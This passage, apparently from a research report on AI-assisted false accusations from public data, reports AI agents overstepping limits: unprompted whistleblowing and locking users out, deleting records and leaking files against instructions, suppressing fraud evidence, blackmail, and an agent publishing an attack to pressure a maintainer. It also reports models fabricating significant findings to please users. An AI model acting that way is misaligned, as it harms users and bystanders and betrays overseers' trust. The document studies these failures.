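Researchers often preregister a study by publishing their method before they have the data. This offers less protection when an AI model produces the data, for example by labelling documents, because a researcher can secretly reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher publishes the prompt, the settings, the planned analysis and the rules for which future models qualify, then uses the first qualifying model released afterwards.

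One of their tests resembles a false accusation. They asked models whether humans or AI had written a set of scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any "AI" label was almost certainly wrong. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a combination as a successful manipulation if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. When a combination succeeded on one model, it failed on the next 73.9% of the time. In a second task, comparing calories in food diaries, the figure was 72.7%.

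Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, and 6 of the 7 combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on it. That is encouraging, but seven is a small sample. The food diary test also had a low threshold, counting a combination as a manipulation if at least 53% of the answers favoured the desired conclusion. With 100 diary pairs, coin flips would reach that about 31% of the time, so some combinations may have failed on Grok 4.20 only because their earlier success was luck.

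The protocol could help an amateur who wants a model to label thousands of released emails as suspicious or innocent, if he is willing to wait for the next release. It would do little for the clinic, because the jump in billing is in the data and every new model would find it.

### Wording a flag and resisting suspicion

A model can get the facts right and still describe them in a way that suggests wrongdoing. Balani and Panda scored tone separately from facts. When the data clearly showed no effect, asking for the strongest positive case never changed the model's conclusion, but it changed the tone of 27 out of 30 reports.

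A model could reduce false accusations by wording results as flags, such as "billing quadrupled, cause unknown", and keeping the word "fraud" for evidence that points to deception. The wording still has to reflect the strength of the evidence. If the model used the same cautious phrase for everything, readers would learn to ignore it, and bills for patients who had already died would sound no worse than rapid growth.

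Newer models seem less influenced by a belief stated in the prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment using Miao and colleagues' prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents given the anti-immigration belief found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 given the opposite belief found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

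This improvement did not carry over to requests for a finding, where GPT-6 Luna found significant effects in nearly all the datasets that contained none. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its most striking result, explaining that it had tried about 30 analyses and that choosing the best would exaggerate the evidence. But in the simulated trial, it reported nonexistent significant effects 74% of the time. So a developer can't assume from one good test that a model will resist a suspicious user in general.

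### Faces, names and developers' rules

An investigator loses almost nothing when a model refuses to invent the hidden part of a face, because the invented part would contain no evidence about who the person is. The model can still describe what the camera recorded, such as a tattoo or the lettering on a hat.

A model that refused to name any private person would hinder some useful investigations. Some of the Sedition Hunters relied on face search, and a reporter checking a clinic needs to know who owns it. A model could instead look up an owner in a public register but decline to identify a stranger from a photograph. It could also help prepare a confidential tip but decline to write a public accusation. The effect of these proposals on false accusations is unknown.

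Developers' published rules cover parts of the problem. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit defamation and building facial recognition databases without consent. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude refuses to name people in images. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, dated December 2024, bars tracking people without their consent but allows exceptions where the public benefit is substantial. xAI's acceptable use policy, from January 2025, prohibits violating a person's privacy, but a year later Grok generated made-up faces for the masked agent in Minneapolis.

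Such policies mostly list what users may not do. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

### Agents that report wrongdoing on their own

An AI agent with access to email could also make an accusation that its user never asked for. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes did this in tests. According to the passage Willison quotes, this happened when users were doing something seriously wrong, the model could run commands on a computer, and it had been given an instruction like "take initiative". It might then lock users out of systems or send mass emails to the media and law enforcement. The Decoder's *Claude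 Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes a test set at a fictional drug company, in which the model found evidence of manipulated trial data and wrote to two federal agencies and a newsroom.

Anthropic said that whistleblowing by an AI agent might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information, as anyone searching public data usually does. A classifier found 58 cases of surprising, high-impact action by Claude Opus 4 in 414 test conversations, compared with 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The counts include other kinds of action, and many of the tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so they do not show how often the models would report people in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had seen the whistleblowing only in tests that gave the model broad access to tools and unusual instructions.

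Company policy has since moved against unprompted reporting. OpenAI's Model Spec of September 2025 lists whistleblowing among the goals a model should not adopt for itself. Claude's Constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because its judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. Claude can still refuse to help or raise its concerns with the people it is working for.

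Models don't follow such policies reliably. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model sent investors a misleading notice and deleted the record of the payment at his request, though it refused to fake the board's approval. In another, it leaked facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and warned investors not to rely on the notice, even though the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues searched for dramatic failures, so these runs don't show how often models would behave in either way in practice.

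Other tests also found failures in both directions. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* used 128 scenarios with documents that suggested wrongdoing by an organisation. Open-source models overrode their instructions in up to 47.7% of cases, a figure that covers tampering with evidence and taking data as well as whistleblowing. In *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026), most of the 16 models tested chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits.

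These results are weak evidence about false accusations, because the scenarios were built around wrongdoing or signs of it. A better test would pair each scenario with an innocent version. In one, for example, the board could have approved the founder's payment, with the approval saved in a folder the agent hadn't opened. Even rare mistakes could matter if agents were widely used. If they worked for a million honest businesses and wrongly reported one in 10,000, they would make 100 false reports.

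Lynch and colleagues describe how an autonomous agent published an article attacking the volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected the agent's code. The agent was trying to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Objections

Most of the behaviours described here add information instead of withholding help. A reporter would want to know about the takeover before publishing, and a list of failed searches could keep a lawyer from filing a weak case. Journalists and whistleblowers may still reasonably worry that a cautious model will refuse to help them. A nurse with proof of false billing has to name her employer to report it, and a model can't easily tell her from someone with a grudge. A model that is too sceptical could also talk someone out of reporting a real fraud. When asked for brutal criticism, a model can cast doubt on a real effect, as one did for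 Balani and Panda.

Users can also delete a model's caveats before they post. Statcheck's warning to check its results by hand did not prevent the false reports from going online, and a sheriff's office shared an altered picture of a suspect with Grok's watermark still on it. A caveat in the main sentence is harder to leave out by accident than one at the end. If the model writes "billing quadrupled when a neighbouring clinic closed", the user has to rewrite the sentence to make it an accusation. A dishonest user will do that, though the chat history could later count against them in court.

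People can also switch to a less careful model. On the minimum-wage data, for example, three GPT models favoured significant findings and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. People can also download open models and remove their refusals. Better behaviour by one company's model will therefore not stop someone determined to accuse a particular clinic. It could still help the man with the billing file, who wanted to find fraud and didn't know to look for a takeover. Only the companies' usage records could show how many users resemble him and how many would go elsewhere after a careful answer.

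## Safeguards at platforms, data publishers and newsrooms

An amateur investigator who ignores an AI model's warnings, or switches to a less cautious model, still needs data to search and somewhere to post the result. Publishers of public records can therefore reduce false accusations before the analysis starts, and platforms can do so after it ends. Journalists also find suspicious patterns in public data, and some of their habits for checking these patterns take almost no effort to copy.

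### What platforms forbid

Most large platforms ban publishing people's private details but usually allow accusations. X's *Private Content* (2024) bars posting home addresses, identity documents and private phone numbers without permission. It does not treat names, workplaces or "gossip, rumors, accusations, and allegations" as private. Under this policy, the post that called the invented clinic a fraud could stay up, and X would have to remove only the later post with the owner's home address.

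Meta's *Privacy Violations* also bans full home addresses. It bans even a street name when people share it to organise protests at someone's home or surveillance of the resident. But it makes an exception for contacting a business or service provider. A home day care is both a residence and a business, so it isn't obvious which rule would apply to a post that sends strangers to one.

YouTube's harassment policy also bans revealing home addresses. Separately, people can ask YouTube to remove videos that identify them, including those that show a realistic AI imitation of their face. TikTok similarly bans sharing personal information that could lead to harm, according to ConductAtlas' *Privacy and Personal Information Prohibition*.

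TikTok has come closer than the others to a rule about unconfirmed suspects. A version of its *Integrity and Authenticity* policy that applied until September 2025 kept unverified information about emergencies and unfolding events out of the main feed. Such a rule limits how many people see a guess without requiring anyone to decide whether it is wrong. It would have suited the search for the masked agent in Minneapolis, but not a claim about a clinic's billing, because that is not an emergency.

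Reddit already banned posting personal information before its users named the wrong man after the Boston bombing, according to its apology, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Boston Marathon Bombings*. Afterwards, it enforced the ban more quickly. When a gunman attacked the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013, users started a forum called "findnavyyardshooters", with instructions to post personal information only if "you are really sure". Reddit had shut it down by the next day, according to The Escapist's *Reddit Bans Subreddit Trying to Find Navy Yard Shooters*.

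X restricted Grok's image tools within days of the false pictures of the agent, but it did so because people had been using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). It then announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). TechSpot relayed reports that users could easily get round the block.

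This block would not have stopped the pictures of the agent, because removing a mask doesn't involve revealing clothing. X's privacy policy would not have helped the gun shop owner much either. It lets people report photographs of themselves that others posted without consent, but this picture showed a face that Grok had made up and that only resembled his. Labels on AI images might have warned some readers, but platforms mostly decide for themselves whether to add labels and how strictly to apply them, as Fiorella told CTV News Channel in an interview reported by CP24.

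### How fast Community Notes work

X also lets users attach corrections to posts. Volunteers write these Community Notes and rate one another's, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula, which predicts each rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

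The last term accounts for praise that comes from only one political side. The remainder is the note's helpfulness score, which must reach 0.40. The formula pulls this score towards zero when a note has few ratings. A note whose ratings average 0.6 above what the other terms predict needs 18 ratings to pass, and one whose ratings average 0.5 above needs 36.

The requirement stops a handful of allies from getting a note approved on their own, but it puts little-known victims at a disadvantage. A false post about a small clinic could do serious harm if 2,000 local people read it, and few of them would be volunteers who rate notes. Those few would also need evidence, and the clinic did not put its takeover papers online until the third day.

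Laprevotte cites earlier research which found that only 9% of notes on X ever appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta's version had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. For health posts on X, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that someone typically took six to seven hours to write a note, and raters took about as long again to reach a verdict.

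These delays matter because most sharing happens early. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. They compared each noted post with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never got one themselves. On average, a note cut later reposts by 46.1%, but the post's total reposts by only 11.6%.

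| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A note that takes 26 hours falls in the third row. In the slowest group, posts gained views 13.6% faster than expected after the note appeared, so a very late correction may draw new attention to an old accusation. Notes about altered media were among the most effective, which is encouraging for cases like the unmasked faces. But posts that get quick notes may differ from the rest in other ways, so speed alone may not explain the differences.

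AI has since made writing notes faster. X has accepted notes from AI writers since September 2025, and Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of public notes has risen by 86%. Their own AI writer is first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where somebody else also writes one. But people still have to rate every note, and 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes already published. In a replay of past data, this rule published many more notes, but the notes that X also published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

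Many false posts on X never get a Community Note. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found none on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The think tank Demos found that users also saw hardly any notes during the British riots of 2024, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*. The riots followed false claims about the identity of a man who had killed three girls.

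Asking a chatbot is quicker than waiting for a note, but the answer can contain a new false accusation. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) mentions an Al Jazeera report that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash.

### Slowing people down before they post

Platforms can also make it take more effort to accuse someone. In 2016 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, changed its form for reporting suspicious people. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new form asked what the person was doing. Users who described the person's appearance had to give details such as hair, clothing and shoes, and could not continue if they gave only the person's race. Nextdoor reported that racial profiling fell by 75% and that the number of people who abandoned the form rose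 by 50%. These are unpublished company figures, and they don't show how many of the abandoned reports were worth making.

A form for fraud accusations could ask which record supports the claim and what the accused business said in reply. The man with the billing file would have had to leave the reply blank, which might have prompted him to call the business.

General reminders to be careful do much less. Glauser describes ads that asked people to consider accuracy before sharing. Among people who had shared misinformation before, the ads reduced such sharing by 2.6% in a Facebook study of 33 million users and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report null results from two campaigns that targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated video.

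Interrupting people as they share a particular post may work better. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), 66% to 78% of participants who had chosen to share disinformation still chose to after a prompt, depending on the type of prompt. The experiment measured what people said they would share, and some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice.

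Platforms can slow the spread of false accusations by limiting mass sharing, which doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Garland and colleagues give the example of WhatsApp, which restricted bulk forwarding after false messages in India contributed to lynchings. Such limits slow true warnings just as much, but they give the accused time to respond.

### Complaints under European and British law

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires websites that host users' posts to let anyone report illegal content, which generally includes defamation. The person reporting has to identify the post and explain why it is illegal. The platform must decide without undue delay and tell that person its decision. If it removes the post, it must normally tell the author why.

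Whoever loses can challenge the decision through the platform's own complaints system for at least six months, and the platform may not leave these challenges entirely to software. They can then go to an independent dispute body, which charges users little or nothing, but the platform doesn't have to accept its ruling. Small companies are exempt from both appeal stages. People can also complain to their national regulator if a platform ignores its duties.

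The main difficulty is that a moderator can't tell from a post whether a clinic committed fraud. Under the Act, a report puts the platform on notice only if it would let a careful reader see that the post is illegal without a detailed legal examination. An owner who attaches the takeover papers is therefore in a much stronger position than one who simply denies the charge.

Britain's Online Safety Act helps less with a false accusation than with the threats and harassment that often follow it. The Act's duties on illegal content cover criminal offences, including threats and harassment, but defamation is a civil matter. Platforms must accept complaints about illegal content, but Ofcom, the regulator, does not rule on individual cases.

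In England and Wales, an older law gives victims of anonymous posters a better route. Under section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 and its regulations, the victim sends the website a notice, and the website has 48 hours to forward it to the poster. If the poster doesn't answer within five days, the website must remove the post to keep its legal defence. A poster who wants the accusation to stay up must give the website a name and postal address, which may make some people reconsider. However, the process can take about a week, and an accusation can spread in an afternoon.

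### Designing a data release

Many of the false flags described earlier came from facts the publisher knew, or could have looked up, and left out of the release.

| What the publisher could add | Mistake it would make less likely |
|---|---|
| A note that patient counts are monthly | Adding up 12 months and counting the same people repeatedly |
| Warnings about states and months with poor records | Reading a drop in payments at the end of 2024 as a provider vanishing with the money |
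| Labels for government bodies and group practices | Ranking a nurse against a county health department |
| A link between old and new billing numbers after a takeover | Accusing the invented clinic of fraud |
| The type and source of each released document | Describing men from a photo lineup as likely incriminated |

Where possible, data publishers should put these additions in the data file as well as in a separate guide. The man with the billing file would not have opened a guide, but an AI analyst that loads a table reads in every column. A column marking takeovers could have changed his ranking before he saw it. The warnings also need to be specific, as does a model's list of innocent explanations.

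Publishers can also let people respond to data about them. CMS does this in Open Payments, its public database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors. Doctors have 45 days to review and dispute entries before publication, and CMS marks disputes that remain unresolved. This would be harder with more than 600,000 Medicaid providers, but a provider could at least attach a short explanation to its record. A fraudulent provider could falsely claim a takeover, so the file would have to show which explanations the state has confirmed.

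The download page is also a good place to link to a private tip form, with fields for the rows in question, the rule the payments seem to break and the innocent explanations the sender has ruled out. In its FOCUS guidance, the Justice Department already asks data miners to consider such explanations before they sue. Such a form could have kept the man's mistaken claim about the clinic private.

These measures are cheap compared with collecting the data, but their effect on false accusations is untested. They would help least when the explanation isn't in any government file, for example when a clinic grew because it hired two popular doctors.

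### What professional investigators do

The UN's human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, issued the Berkeley Protocol in 2020 for people who use online material to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. It divides the work into searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Under the protocol, investigators should develop several working hypotheses without favouring any, and collect no more personal information than they need. When they save a page, they should record its address, the time and a hash. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

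Investigators who follow the protocol verify an item by examining where it came from, the file itself and what it shows. Someone who traced the "clearer" picture of the man suspected of shooting Charlie Kirk back to the FBI's original would have seen that Grok had changed it. The protocol mainly covers images, posts and documents, so it offers less help to someone who has run 200 queries on a billing file.

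Journalists also give people a right of reply: they tell them what a story will allege and allow reasonable time for an answer before publication. Under Britain's broadcasting code, broadcasters are expected to do this whenever a programme alleges wrongdoing. Even a dishonest reply usually contains something a reporter can check, and an honest business may be able to disprove the allegation with one document.

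ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, showed how reporters can use AI to look for innocent cases. In early 2025 Senator Ted Cruz released a database of about 3,500 science grants that he said promoted "radical political perspectives" or "neo-Marxist theories". His staff had searched project descriptions for 699 terms. They tried to allow for different meanings but did not read every grant. With so many terms, accidental matches are almost inevitable. If each term independently had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing innocently in a description, about half of all harmless grants would contain at least one.

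ProPublica asked one of the models behind ChatGPT to read all the grant descriptions as an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or diversity programmes, and to explain how each grant might fit. The reporters were most interested in the grants for which the model found no explanation, and they read the researchers' full summaries of those and many others themselves. One was a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, which apparently matched because its summary contained "diversify" and "female". Another project was developing a device to stop severe bleeding and mentioned "victims" and "trauma". In a third, about sensors for infectious diseases, "POC" stood for "point of care", not "people of color".

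Because the prompt requested incriminating readings, any the model supplied would have been weak evidence against a grant. A blank was more informative, because it meant the model had returned no connection even when prompted for one. The man with the billing file could do something similar by asking an AI for the strongest case against each clinic and then reading the records of the clinics where that case was weak. ProPublica's test found many bad matches, but ProPublica did not report what share of the 3,500 were wrong, so the test gives no error rate for the list. The reporters also contacted researchers on the list, and asked Cruz's office and the committee's Republicans for comment, but neither the office nor the Republicans replied.

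Newsrooms often treat AI output as leads. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing* describes a system at the Californian news organisation CalMatters that searches legislators' votes, speeches and donations for patterns and shows the results to journalists on a password-protected page. One pattern was that some legislators avoided voting "no" on controversial bills by not voting at all. Reporters investigated it for months before publishing it.

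GIJN also describes a Norwegian team that compared fishing catches with quotas for more than two years and found no clear discrepancies. The team turned its data into a search tool for reporters instead of publishing stories about the boats with the oddest-looking data. An amateur who has given up a weekend may find it harder to accept that there is no story, but loses nothing by dropping the search.

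### What an amateur can afford

An amateur can't spend months on one pattern or pay a lawyer to read a post, but the most useful checks, such as the phone call that would have cleared the clinic, take much less time and money. An email also works if it describes the pattern, asks a specific question and allows a few days for an answer. It is better than a visit to someone's home, which can frighten people whatever the visitor intends.

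Reading every flagged record in full takes perhaps a day for a list of ten. Writing down three explanations, at least two of them innocent, and saving the pages to a free web archive each take minutes. A friend who hasn't seen the ranking can read the draft and ask how the writer knows each claim is true. The man could also publish the pattern without the name, for example by asking why billing under some numbers quadruples in a month, and someone who knows about takeovers would probably tell him.

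### Objections

The most serious objection to stronger platform rules is that they would lead platforms to remove true accusations. A platform may be sued for leaving up a false post but usually loses nothing by taking down a true one, so it has a reason to remove anything that draws a complaint. Dishonest businesses would complain as readily as honest ones, and could pay someone to do it. A complete ban on naming suspects would also have applied to the journalists who identified the agent in Minneapolis from public records.

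Even rules restricting the sharing of home addresses have drawbacks. Meta acknowledged in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information* that access to home addresses can be an important tool for journalism and civic activism. Appeals under the European law address some of these drawbacks, but only when the post's author uses them. Slowing a post's spread, or showing the accused person's reply beside it, avoids much of the problem because the accusation stays available.

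Officials can also use the risk of false accusations as an excuse to withhold records. An agency embarrassed by its own payments could say it was protecting honest providers, and outsiders would have no way to check. Most of the changes in the table avoid this problem because they add information. Secrecy can also make innocent people look guilty, as when the Justice Department blacked out the names of men from a photo lineup and then revealed them without explanation.

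A private tip line can protect people from false public accusations only if the public trusts it. People who believe that the state ignores tips will post their suspicions instead, and sometimes the state does ignore tips. AI could make the problem worse by producing more tips than officials can read. If amateurs sent a state 10,000 tips and each took three hours to check, the work would take about 17 full-time employees a year. An agency could give every tip a reference number and a deadline, and publish how many it received, investigated and found to be mistaken.

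Computer security researchers customarily report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has repaired it. An amateur who sends the state a tip about a clinic could set a similar deadline. But a security researcher can usually demonstrate the flaw, whereas an unanswered tip is no better supported after 90 days than on the day it was sent. If the deadline passes, the amateur could fairly publish the pattern and the fact that the state had not replied, without naming the clinic.
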